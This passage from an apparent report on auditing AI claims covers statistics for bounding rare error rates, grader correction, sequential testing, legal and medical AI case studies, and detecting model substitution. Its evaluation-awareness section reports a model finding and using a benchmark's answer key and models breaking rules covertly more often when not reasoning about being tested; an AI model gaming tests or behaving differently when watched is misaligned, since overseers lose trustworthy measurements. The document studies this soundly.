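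The rules left other gaps too, so two competent auditors could follow them and publish different results for the same tool. An employer could exclude some historical data if it disclosed the exclusion. Auditors could use artificial applicants when there was too little real data, but the rules did not specify how to construct them. It was also unclear whether the audit covered the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

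### What a clean sample can show

Vendors often claim that a serious error is very rare, and a reviewer's sample may contain none at all. This does not mean that the rate is zero. Suppose each output has the same probability *p* of containing a severe error, and that errors occur independently. The probability that *n* outputs contain no severe error is:

(1 − p)^n

The reviewer looks for the value of *p* at which a clean sample would be only 5% likely, so sets this expression equal to 0.05 and solves for *p*:

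upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large samples this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Outputs checked, with no severe error | 95% upper limit on the severe error rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |
| 300,000 | 0.0010%, or 1 in 100,000 |

If the true rate were at or above the limit, a clean sample of that size would turn up at most 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, because that probability would also depend on what the reviewer believed beforehand. Supply Ontario gave each scribe two recordings, which corresponds to the first row, so even two perfect notes would have been compatible with a product that failed three times out of four.

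To support a claim of fewer than one severe error per 100,000 outputs, a reviewer would need 299,572 outputs with no severe errors. Vendors whose claims are true could often fail this test. A product with one severe error per 200,000 outputs, half the claimed rate, would pass only 22% of the time. A test that allows one severe error would need about 474,000 outputs, and the reviewer would have to choose it before starting.

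Contradicting such a claim takes much less work than confirming it. If the reviewer plans to check 5,000 randomly chosen outputs and finds even one severe error, the claim is doubtful, because a product that met it would have less than a 5% chance of producing any severe errors in a sample that small.

#### The Pieces settlement

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, advertised software that summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company claimed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. The two limits are equal, although the labels suggest two kinds of error.

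In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Pieces and said its investigation had found the figures "likely inaccurate". The company denied wrongdoing and said it had not misrepresented its hallucination rate. The settlement imposed no financial penalty and left the true rate unknown.

The company's earlier publicity shows why a reported error rate needs a clear definition and units. In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced a severe hallucination rate below 0.1%. A summary line in the same release gave the rate as "<.001", which matches if read as a proportion. The later figure of 0.001% is 100 times lower. Pieces had said that its error rate was improving rapidly, so the software may have become much better. The company may also have changed what it counted as severe. A hospital could not tell from the percentages which had happened.

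By the time of the settlement, Pieces had reported more than 5.4 million summaries, so there were plenty to test, but checking them is laborious. If a clinician took ten minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, checking 300,000 would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work.

The settlement's terms address part of the problem. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) explains that for five years, Pieces must either give a definition and the method of calculation with any such figure in its marketing or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the figure. With the definition and method, a hospital could at least see how many summaries someone had checked and what that person was looking for. Neither option, as WilmerHale describes them, sets a minimum sample size.

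For comparison, Stanford University reports feedback on 100 summaries from its MedAgentBrief pilot, with no severe harm. If those summaries were a random sample, the upper limit on the rate of severe harm would be about 3%, roughly 3,000 times the one in 100,000 that Pieces advertised. That result could be enough to justify continuing a supervised pilot, but it is far from enough to support a claim like Pieces's.

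### Related outputs

The calculation so far assumes that errors are independent, and they often aren't. A scribe that transcribes one doctor's accent poorly may make the same mistake in many of her notes, so the reviewer learns less from her twentieth note than from another doctor's first.

Statisticians allow for this by estimating an effective sample size. Suppose the reviewer checks *n* notes in all, with *m* from each doctor. Let ρ be the correlation between errors in two notes from the same doctor, from 0 for no connection to 1 if they always succeed or fail together. Then:

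effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Each note shares a doctor with *m* − 1 others, and each of these pairs adds uncertainty to the estimated error rate in proportion to ρ, the correlation between errors in the same doctor's notes. The effective sample size falls from *n*, the total number of notes, when ρ is 0 to the number of doctors when ρ is 1. With 20 notes from each of 50 doctors, a correlation of 0.2 reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 208. If none of the notes contains an error, this raises the upper limit on the error rate from 0.3% to 1.4%.

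The reviewer can't estimate ρ from a clean sample because it has no errors to compare. They can borrow a value from an earlier test or, more cautiously, count each doctor once. In this example, counting each doctor once would give a sample of 50 and an upper limit of 5.8%. Sampling fewer notes from more doctors would usually be better.

Related questions cause another problem if a developer can tune the system on some of them. A system tuned on one question about a tenant's deposit may do unusually well on a reworded version. Liang and colleagues therefore put all questions about the same legal issue in the same set when they divided their 2,000 questions between development and testing.

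### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Checking thousands of outputs by hand is expensive, so reviewers often have another language model grade them. The grader will miss some errors and flag some correct outputs. Reviewers can adjust for these mistakes after testing the grader on outputs that experts have already checked. The test measures the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of real errors it flags, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs it flags.

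The flagged outputs are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

Rearranging gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

Suppose a grader flags 6% of a scribe's notes, with a false alarm rate of 4% and a sensitivity of 90%. The true error rate is (6% − 4%) / (90% − 4%), or about 2.3%. About 23 of every 1,000 notes therefore have errors, and the grader catches 21 of them. It also flags 39 of the 977 correct notes, so nearly two-thirds of its flags are wrong. A reviewer who reported the raw 6% as the error rate would more than double the true figure.

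Errors in measuring the grader's accuracy carry over into the corrected figure. If the grader flagged eight of 200 correct notes, its real false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. The scribe's error rate would be about 4.5% if the false alarm rate were 2%, but at 6% or more, false alarms alone could explain all the flags. The grader's error rates may also be different on the new notes, for instance if those notes come from a specialty that wasn't included when its accuracy was measured.

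When errors are very rare, even a good grader's flags are mostly false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 300 correct outputs in a sample of 300,000, while a claim of one severe error per 100,000 allows for about three real ones. The practical solution is for experts to examine everything the grader flags, which removes the false alarms but does not recover the errors the grader missed. If the grader catches 90% of real errors and the experts find none among the flags, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/(0.9 × n), where n is the number of outputs sampled, so the reviewer needs roughly 333,000 outputs instead of 300,000.

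Human graders can also be wrong. Magesh and colleagues had a fourth person re-grade 48 answers without seeing the original grades, and the two sets of grades agreed 85.4% of the time. This suggests the definitions were clear enough for different people to apply, but agreement does not measure how often the graders were right, because two lawyers can make the same mistake.

### Stopping early and changing course

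A reviewer who finds several serious errors in the first 50 outputs will not want to pay for thousands more, but ordinary statistical tests assume that the reviewer fixed the sample size in advance. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that if the reviewer tests the data after every output and stops at the first significant result, each test is another chance to reject a true claim by luck. A reviewer who keeps testing for long enough is certain to do so eventually.

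Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. The statistician Abraham Wald published the classic version in 1945, and it is simple enough to do on paper. Suppose a vendor claims that at most 1% of notes name a wrong drug, and the reviewer wants to detect a rate of 5%. The reviewer starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each note:

- for a wrong drug, multiply by 0.05/0.01, which is 5
- for a correct drug, multiply by 0.95/0.99, which is about 0.96

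If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, since (0.01 × 5) + (0.99 × 0.95/0.99) = 1. The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one dollar and cannot borrow has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The reviewer can therefore declare the claim contradicted as soon as the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of rejecting a true claim, even if they check the score after every note and stop at any point. For example, three wrong drugs in the first 47 notes would raise the score above 20.

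A second score, which uses the reciprocals of the first score's multipliers, tests the opposite presumption that the rate is at least 5%. It reaches 20 after 73 clean notes. A reviewer who had committed to a fixed sample would have needed only 59 clean notes to reject the same presumption. The sequential test needs 14 more because it lets the reviewer stop at any time.

#### Choosing inputs in the light of results

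Zhou and colleagues extend this idea to reviewers who also change what they test as they go. If a scribe makes two mistakes with elderly patients, for example, the reviewer might concentrate on those patients. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it rules out estimating the average error rate, since the reviewer has sought out difficult cases.

They propose testing two other hypotheses. The first is that the system meets the required standard on every sufficiently large group of inputs. Evidence against it shows that the system has a weak spot. The second is that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a weak spot, and evidence against it means that the system has passed this audit. A pass shows that the system is reliable in general only if the auditor's strategy is good enough to find any weak spot that exists. A vendor who reports that a system "passed adaptive testing" should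 therefore also say how the tester searched. Their method sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations.

Sequential tests are least efficient when the true value is close to the limit. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested whether classifiers treated two groups similarly enough to meet a set tolerance. When the gap was near the tolerance, the audit often ran out of queries without reaching a conclusion. The reviewer should then report the result as inconclusive rather than pick whichever side is slightly ahead. Pitsiorlas and colleagues acknowledge that their stopping thresholds are practical settings and do not guarantee an exact error rate, so a reviewer who uses a similar method should not promise a 5% risk of error.

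Testing many claims raises the risk of a wrong finding, just as looking many times does. If a reviewer tests 20 claims independently, each with a 5% risk of a wrong finding, the risk of at least one wrong finding is 64%. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% among the claims, allowing 0.25% for each. For samples with no failures, this raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 6/n, so each claim needs twice as many outputs to reach the same limit.

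### An insurer's road-safety chatbot

Reviewers seldom have ideal conditions for these tests. The AI Verify Foundation published a case study in which Verify AI, a separate firm, tested a chatbot that gives safe-driving advice on a multinational insurer's website. The chatbot looks up answers in a public document of about 200 pages and uses a language model to write replies.

The insurer did not disclose the model or the details of its safeguards. Verify AI could see only the chatbot's final replies. Questions were limited to 300 characters, and the chatbot stopped answering after ten consecutive questions. The length limit does little harm to the test if the public faces it too. Because their access was restricted, the testers wrote software to manage the conversations and record the replies.

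The testers used about 10,000 ordinary questions, 100,000 questions on driving that the document might not cover, and 50,000 hostile ones meant to make the chatbot misbehave. They divided the document into passages and had a language model write the ordinary questions from each one. Another model judged whether the chatbot's reply matched the passage, and simpler software checked the citation. People checked samples of the judging model's work because Verify AI considered such models unreliable without safeguards.

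The 10,000 questions are on 200 pages, or about 50 per page. If questions on the same page had a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample would be about 1,700. That would be ample for estimating the rate of a common error, but not for supporting a claim that dangerous advice is extremely rare.

The testers also found that many of the replies they had counted as errors were refusals to answer reasonable questions. A refusal is a nuisance to a driver who wants to know the stopping distance on a wet road, but a wrong answer could be dangerous. If an accuracy score combines the two, the insurer cannot tell from it whether to improve the chatbot's knowledge or loosen its safeguards. Verify AI tracked refusals separately for this reason.

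The case study reports that hallucinations were "frequent" but hard to verify because the testers could not see which passages the chatbot had retrieved. The published account contradicts any claim that the chatbot never hallucinates, but it gives no error rate, so a driver deciding whether to rely on the chatbot's advice learns little about how often it is wrong. The test took Verify AI's staff about 38 hours and the insurer's staff about eight, and the commercial language models cost less than £1,000.

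### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Magesh and colleagues faced similar restrictions but published the error rates they found. They tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two tools from Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three retrieve legal documents before answering, which the vendors had promoted as a way to avoid hallucinations. The researchers pasted 202 questions into each product by hand and graded the answers themselves. At first they could not test the Westlaw tool. According to LawSites (2024), Thomson Reuters agreed to give them access shortly after they released their first report.

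Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers to 65% of the questions, the Westlaw tool to 41% and Ask Practical Law AI to 19%. Ask Practical Law AI scored low mainly because 62% of its answers were incomplete. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one in six questions, and the Westlaw tool on about a third. All three did better than GPT-4, a general-purpose model tested without access to legal documents.

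These results contradict any claim that the tools produce no false or unsupported statements. LexisNexis's narrower promise about linked citations is harder to contradict, because the links did lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues argue that this promise is close to worthless, since a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also satisfy it. They are right about its value to lawyers, but a reviewer should still report separately on whether the claim is true as worded and whether it is true as a lawyer would understand it.

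The percentages are less reliable as estimates of how often practising lawyers would encounter a hallucination. With 202 questions, sampling error alone puts the Westlaw rate between about 27% and 40%. More importantly, the questions were not a random sample of lawyers' work. The researchers wrote many of them to test known difficulties, such as overturned cases and disagreements between courts, and 22 contained a false premise. Hallucinations occurred in every category, including ordinary research questions, so the difficult questions do not explain the whole result.

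The comparison between products also depends on the unit of measurement. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. A longer answer has more chances to contain an error, and one false statement was enough for the whole answer to count as hallucinated. Scoring each statement separately might have narrowed the gap. But the rate per answer may be more useful to a lawyer who has to check the entire answer before using it.

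#### Newer tests

Magesh and colleagues put their questions to the tools between March and May 2024, which is a long time ago for products of this kind. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution about relying on the study now because it appears to describe older versions.

A newer test shows better results but covers different products. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT on 200 questions from American law firms in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The four products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and all beat a group of lawyers working without generative AI. Scores were 14 points lower on average on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction.

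These results do not show that hallucinations fell from a third to a fifth. Vals AI awarded partial credit and used its own scoring criteria, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 20% of the answers contained a false statement. The products were also different. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were all missing from the benchmark.

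Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. This can make a market look better than it is, because vendors with poor scores have the most reason to withdraw. The published scores can still be accurate, but they are evidence only about the four products that remained.

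beSpacific reports that in April 2026, in *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer tool from Westlaw, a market leader. One brief cannot show how often the tool makes mistakes. To estimate that, a reviewer would need a random sample of the tool's answers and a way to distinguish its errors from the lawyer's.

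## Whether the tested system is the one people use

A test result holds for the version, settings and inputs that the reviewer used, and anyone who applies it to something else needs a reason to think the difference doesn't matter. For example, a lawyer who looks up the 2024 error rates for legal research tools will be using later versions, perhaps with different settings, and asking them different questions. The lawyer could be misled by those rates even if the researchers made no mistakes.

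### Four ways to audit the wrong thing

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues use "abstraction error" to mean a wrong conclusion reached by treating one part of a company or its technology as representative of the whole. They describe four kinds, and think these errors are likely in AI partly because reviewers tend to audit whatever is easiest to examine, often without meaning to.

Besides its public product, a developer may have preview versions for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, research models that only staff use, and internal tools with wider permissions. A reviewer could correctly find the public product well controlled and miss a riskier system elsewhere, such as the human feedback platforms that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not cover.

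Settings can also change after the test, even if the model stays the same. The operator might add a tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to another model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model). Two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. A review of Grok that ended the day before one of these incidents would not have covered the altered instructions.

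Components that pass their own tests can be unsafe when combined. Suppose the email agent from earlier sections has one component that summarises confidential files accurately and another that never sends an attachment without approval. Together they could still put a confidential summary in the body of an email, where the approval rule doesn't apply. A system can also be safer than the model inside it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out that strong controls can keep risk low even when a model has worrying abilities, so a test of the model alone may overstate the system's risk.

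The last error is to take strong product security as a sign of strong internal security. A company may protect its public service with logins, rate limits and monitoring for abuse, but leave its stored model weights exposed. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without those safeguards. According to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

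One proposal is to audit the company as a whole, including its models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. Hardware is included partly because records of computing use can reveal an undisclosed training run or internal system. This makes sense for a regulator worried about catastrophic misuse, but a clinic buying an AI scribe could hardly commission such an audit, and most of the developer's other models are irrelevant to it. The clinic mainly needs to know that its doctors will use the model the reviewer tested, with the same settings and connected to the same software.

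### Checking which model a service is running

Many customers reach a model through a reseller, which passes on their requests and returns the replies. A reseller can save money by quietly answering with a cheaper model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, including in countries where the developers don't offer them. They found 17 of these services used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints (addresses at which software can reach a particular model) from three of the services. Eleven failed a check of the model's identity, and three more deviated substantially from the official model. On a medical question set, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the shadow services.

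The researchers chose the three services for their popularity, accessibility and range of models, so these proportions don't describe the whole market. But better-documented services can also differ from the original model. *One Token Is Enough* (Brückner, 2026) cites earlier work by Gao and colleagues, who found that a third of the audited endpoints for Meta's openly published Llama model deviated from the published weights.

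A reviewer can check a model's identity from its replies because language models are bad at choosing at random. A model that someone asks for a random number will favour certain numbers, and the favourites differ between models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, built a statistical test on this:

1. Ask a trusted service running the advertised model five simple questions, such as to pick a letter, number or colour, 1,000 times each, and record how often it gives each answer.
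2. Ask the suspect service the same questions 50 times each.
3. For each question, calculate how far the two sets of answers differ.
4. Combine the five results, and reject the match if a difference this large would arise by chance at most 5% of the time.

The third step uses Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which adds up the following quantity over every possible answer from each service:

(observed count − expected count)² / expected count

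The expected counts are those the reviewer would see if both services gave each answer at the same rate. Suppose the trusted service answers 7 in 600 of 1,000 replies and the suspect service does so in 20 of 50. The pooled rate is 620 out of 1,050, or 59%, so the reviewer would expect about 29.5 sevens from the suspect service. With "7" and "anything else" as the only two categories, the statistic is about 7.9, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about once in 200 tests.

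The fourth step uses the Cauchy combination test, a formula that gives most weight to the strongest evidence. If the other four questions showed nothing unusual, each with a probability of 0.5, the combined probability would be about 0.025, still low enough to reject the match. A plain average of the five probabilities would have been too high to reveal the difference.

#### How well the test works

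Miao and colleagues substituted each of 16 models for each of the others, giving 240 combinations of advertised and actual model. They examined four of the advertised models in more detail. With 50 replies per question, the test reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four. With ten replies, this fell to 91.5% for one model and 97.8% for another. An audit of 250 requests cost less than five cents.

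Those success rates give little information about false accusations. Each is an average over 15 impostors and one honest service, so a test with a 99.5% success rate could still reject the honest service up to 8% of the time.

The test also reacts to changes other than a swapped model. When Miao and colleagues changed only the model's settings, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. DeepSeek's model failed at least 99% after moderate ones, such as an instruction to answer in lowercase. A rejection therefore shows that a service behaves differently from the trusted one, but not why, so it isn't enough to accuse the reseller of fraud. Stakeholders who relied on tests of the official service should still want new tests whether the model or its settings changed, since a change of settings may matter as much as a change of model.

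A dishonest reseller could also watch for the five questions, send them to the genuine model, and send everything else to a cheaper one. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can miss this.

#### Services that swap only some requests

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) looked for providers that divert a small share of requests to another model. They used ordinary conversations, programming tasks and mathematics problems, which should be harder for a provider to recognise as a test. The reviewer runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. An honest provider's settings tend to raise or lower this score across the whole batch, while a substitute model adds individual replies that stand out. The method adjusts for the batch-wide shift, counts the replies that are still highly surprising, and flags the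 provider if there are more than honest settings would produce.

The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest. The table shows how often the method detected substitution in 200 requests when the advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B and replies were limited to 400 tokens.

| Substitute model | 5% of requests diverted | 10% diverted | 25% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
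| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a sibling with a different design | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last row is a serious gap because a provider that failed to update some of its servers might produce this pattern without intending to deceive. Doubling the number of requests didn't help. The method also needs the advertised model's weights, so an outside reviewer can't use it on a closed model such as GPT or Claude. In 79% of audits with short replies and 99% of audits with long ones, it flagged a provider that openly adds its own system prompt.

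The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) needs only the text of the replies, and it also estimates what share of requests a service diverts to a substitute model. When the share was 30%, the method detected the diversion 85% of the time on average, counting only pairs of models it could separate well enough. It raised false alarms in 1.7% of audits. The estimated share was within four percentage points of the true share when the researchers had already sampled the substitute.

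The study also compared providers selling the same model. Replies differed detectably in 14 of 15 pairs, which the study attributes to real differences in low-level software and in quantization, a way of storing weights less precisely to save money. A reviewer who tests a model through one provider therefore shouldn't assume the results hold for another.

#### Watching for later changes

Comparing a service with its own earlier behaviour can show whether it has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour for over four months by requesting one token and recording the probabilities of the leading candidates. They found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at the provider Fireworks, or about two per endpoint per year. The rate at Chutes, another provider, was 0.8. At the prices they used, monitoring one endpoint would cost about 14 cents a year.

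This requires grey-box access, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, supplied the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports similar performance from text alone. Its method uses inputs for which the model has more than one leading candidate for the next token, so a small change in the model can alter the reply. Neither method shows whether a change did any harm, but a buyer can take an alarm as a sign that earlier test results may no longer apply.

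All these checks give stronger reasons to doubt a match than to trust one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues say that a matching fingerprint supports a claim about a model's identity but doesn't prove it, and that passing once doesn't show that the service will stay consistent. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite work showing that someone can train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. If the operator cooperates, attestation from a secure enclave can give better evidence, and access to internal signals can help detect a substituted response.

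### When a model behaves differently under test

Even the right model with the right settings may behave differently in a test if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from the unusual style of the questions that it was probably being evaluated, identified the benchmark, found the answer key and used it. A high score on questions answered this way would reveal little about how well the model does ordinary research.

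Anthropic has also looked inside its models for signs that they recognise when they are being tested. It found these signs in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in 16% of cases in a test for destructive behaviour, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. In a separate evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts.

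These figures don't establish that recognising a test changed what the models did. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research on covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking rules. A model behaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they introduced such reasoning.

#### Measuring the difference

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the same behaviour under two sets of conditions:

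evaluation differential = rate under test-like conditions − rate under deployment-like conditions

An overall average can't replace a comparison between trials that look like tests and trials that look like ordinary use. Suppose two models each get equal numbers of both. One follows a safety rule in every test-like trial and never in the others, while the second follows it half the time in both. Both models average 50%, but the gap between the two kinds of trial is 100 percentage points for the first and zero for the second.

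The reviewer first writes down the claim, the behaviour to count, how to score it and any limit it must meet. They then prepare each task in two forms, such as a benchmark's standard wording and the kind of message a customer would send. To check that the forms really differ, people who don't know which is which try to tell them apart. The reviewer runs the same version of the model on both forms, scores the replies in the same way, and reports the difference with an uncertainty interval. Removing suspected clues one at a time can show which ones cause the difference.

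Suppose a vendor claims that its agent takes a forbidden action in fewer than 10% of difficult tasks. A reviewer runs 500 tasks under both test-like and deployment-like conditions, and finds 25 forbidden actions in the first (5%) and 40 in the second (8%). The differential is −3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to zero if the tasks are independent. The rate under deployment-like conditions could plausibly be from 5.6% to 10.4%. The results therefore support the claim for the test conditions but don't settle whether it holds in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend calculating the interval by repeatedly resampling the tasks and conditions, because replies to related tasks are seldom independent.

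How far the reviewer has to restrict a claim depends on its form. A claim that the model can do something under the conditions observed still holds, because the model did it at least once. A claim about how often the model does it in use becomes weaker, though the measured differential (the rate in tests minus the rate in use) may still bound that rate. The reviewer may have to drop a claim that a harmful behaviour stays below a limit. In the paper's hypothetical example, the limit is 10% and a model schemes in 5% of tests, but other evidence puts the differential at −20 percentage points. This implies a rate of 25% in use, which is over the limit even though the model passed the test. If the reviewer can't estimate the differential, the paper classes the claim as undetermined.

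#### What black-box access allows

A reviewer with black-box access can compare the system's behaviour under test conditions and ordinary use, note any replies that mention a test, and try removing clues that it is being tested. These checks can show how much the behaviour differs, but not what inside the model causes the difference. Checking whether the model recognises a test without saying so usually requires the developer's help.

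A reviewer with black-box access can't see how people ordinarily use the system. If the developer alone decides what counts as deployment-like, it can choose conditions that make the difference between test and deployment-like behavior small. Vishwarupe and colleagues want outsiders to be able to contest that choice, and recommend trying several versions of the conditions if customers use the system in different ways. Even then, a model might detect signs of a test that no human rater notices.

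The evidence for the method is thin so far. The paper applies it to published accounts of BrowseComp, Anthropic's internal measurements, and the OpenAI and Apollo experiment, without running any models. None of these accounts included the deployment-like comparison the method requires. The cases show the method would have led to more cautious claims, but not that a reviewer can build convincing deployment-like conditions or that two reviewers would get the same differential.

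For some products, it is simpler to measure behaviour in actual use. A hospital can check a random sample of notes from real consultations, so it doesn't need to estimate how a benchmark result would change in practice. This doesn't work for behaviour that is very rare or too dangerous to wait for.

### From a benchmark to the workplace

People often use a good benchmark score as the first step in a longer argument. A law firm might reason that a model did well on legal questions, so it reasons well about law, so a product built on it will draft good memos, and lawyers will catch any remaining errors. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that such an argument can fail even if there is good evidence for every step. Reynolds calls an inference "projectible" when the evidence justifies extending it from observed cases to specified unobserved cases.

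Two studies form a chain only if the second starts from the result of the first. Reynolds would compare what the researchers tested, which cases they included, under what conditions, which outcome they measured, and for what period. If the studies differ on any of these, someone has to supply evidence that connects them, even if both are described as studies of "legal tasks".

In one of Reynolds's hypothetical examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. A separate study finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from a product that searches for its own sources. A firm couldn't safely conclude from these figures that reviewed memos will almost always be sound, because the benchmark didn't test searching and the lawyers checked only for citations that didn't exist. If the product misses a controlling case in 20% of its searches,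 and nothing in the memo reveals the omission, one memo in five is seriously defective even though both studies are correct.

The firm could fix this by having lawyers look for every kind of defect, but the chain can still fail. Suppose two products each draft 100 memos on the same requests. The product with the lower benchmark score produces 40 defective drafts, mostly with invented citations, and reviewers catch 38. The higher-scoring product produces ten, mostly with missing cases, and reviewers catch seven. Across both products, reviewers catch 45 of 50 defective drafts, or 90%. Applying that rate to the higher-scoring product predicts one defective memo after review, but there are three, compared with two from the other product. The prediction fails even though the studies now match on all five points, because reviewers are worse at catching the kind of errors that the higher-scoring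 product makes.

This is a strong argument against multiplying a benchmark score by an assumed rate of human correction. Reynolds replies that direct evidence from the workplace can replace much of the chain, so the argument doesn't make all evidence useless, even though two studies never match perfectly. A firm can sample its own requests, have the product draft memos, and count the defects left after review. In an invented example, one of 200 memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable is defective after review. This supports a claim that the defect rate for that kind of request is below the firm's limit of 3%. Of another 200 memos, on how much notice an employee should get, 18 are defective after review, which contradicts the same claim for those requests. Neither result applies to a later version of the product.

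Reynolds concedes that existing theories of test validity can already accommodate these requirements, and says the paper contributes a systematic way to check them. Reynolds argues from logic and uses constructed legal results, so the paper doesn't show that reviewers who follow the procedure find more gaps than those who just think carefully.

It does include some real data relevant to updates. In 32 comparisons between models and benchmarks, other researchers had added irrelevant text to the questions. The median change in the overall score was under one percentage point, but the median of the average change per question was nearly seven points, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. A vendor that reports an unchanged average after an update has therefore not shown that the product still works on the questions a particular customer asks.

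### Audits of the assembled system

The aerospace industry has dedicated audits for the places where parts meet. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) attributes the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people, mainly to failures at these places. Boeing updated the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked training in countering its errors.

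A search for similar work on AI found 58 documents, out of 4,259, that treat system integration as central to an audit. These were compared with three conditions that aerospace audits ordinarily meet: an independent outside auditor, a systematic process that follows a standard or certification scheme, and tests of the whole system for risks that arise from the whole system.

Most of the 58 documents lacked an independent outside auditor, and over half didn't specify who the auditor was. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. About two-thirds only proposed an audit method, without applying an existing one. Davis and colleagues consider the third condition met, but they had selected the documents for their attention to integration. Even so, some documents drew conclusions about a system from measurements of its model. For example, one audit of skin-cancer classifiers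 reported only model-level measures such as sensitivity.

These proportions describe published research more than commercial practice. The database searches were from November 2024 and covered mainly academic work, so they may have missed audits by companies and community groups, as well as anything newer. Companies also have little reason to publish audits with bad results.

The review helps explain why such audits are difficult. The parts often belong to different firms, but only about a quarter of the documents discussed involving outside vendors, and model providers rarely worked directly with firms building products on their models. A clinic whose scribe runs on another company's model would probably need a contract requiring both firms to cooperate before a reviewer could test how the parts work together.

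## What the evidence shows about each claim

After collecting logs, test results and checks on which model was running, a reviewer still has to decide whether the evidence settles the claim. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend setting out the reasoning as an assurance case, which engineers use to justify putting aircraft and other critical systems into service. An assurance case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument explaining why the evidence establishes the claim.

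### Building the argument and trying to break it

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether its AI scribe names a wrong drug in fewer than one note in 100. A pharmacist compares 1,000 of the notes from March with the recordings and finds no wrong drugs. Bloomfield and Rushby would call this result the measured claim. The clinic needs what they call the useful claim, which is that the error rate in March was below 1%.

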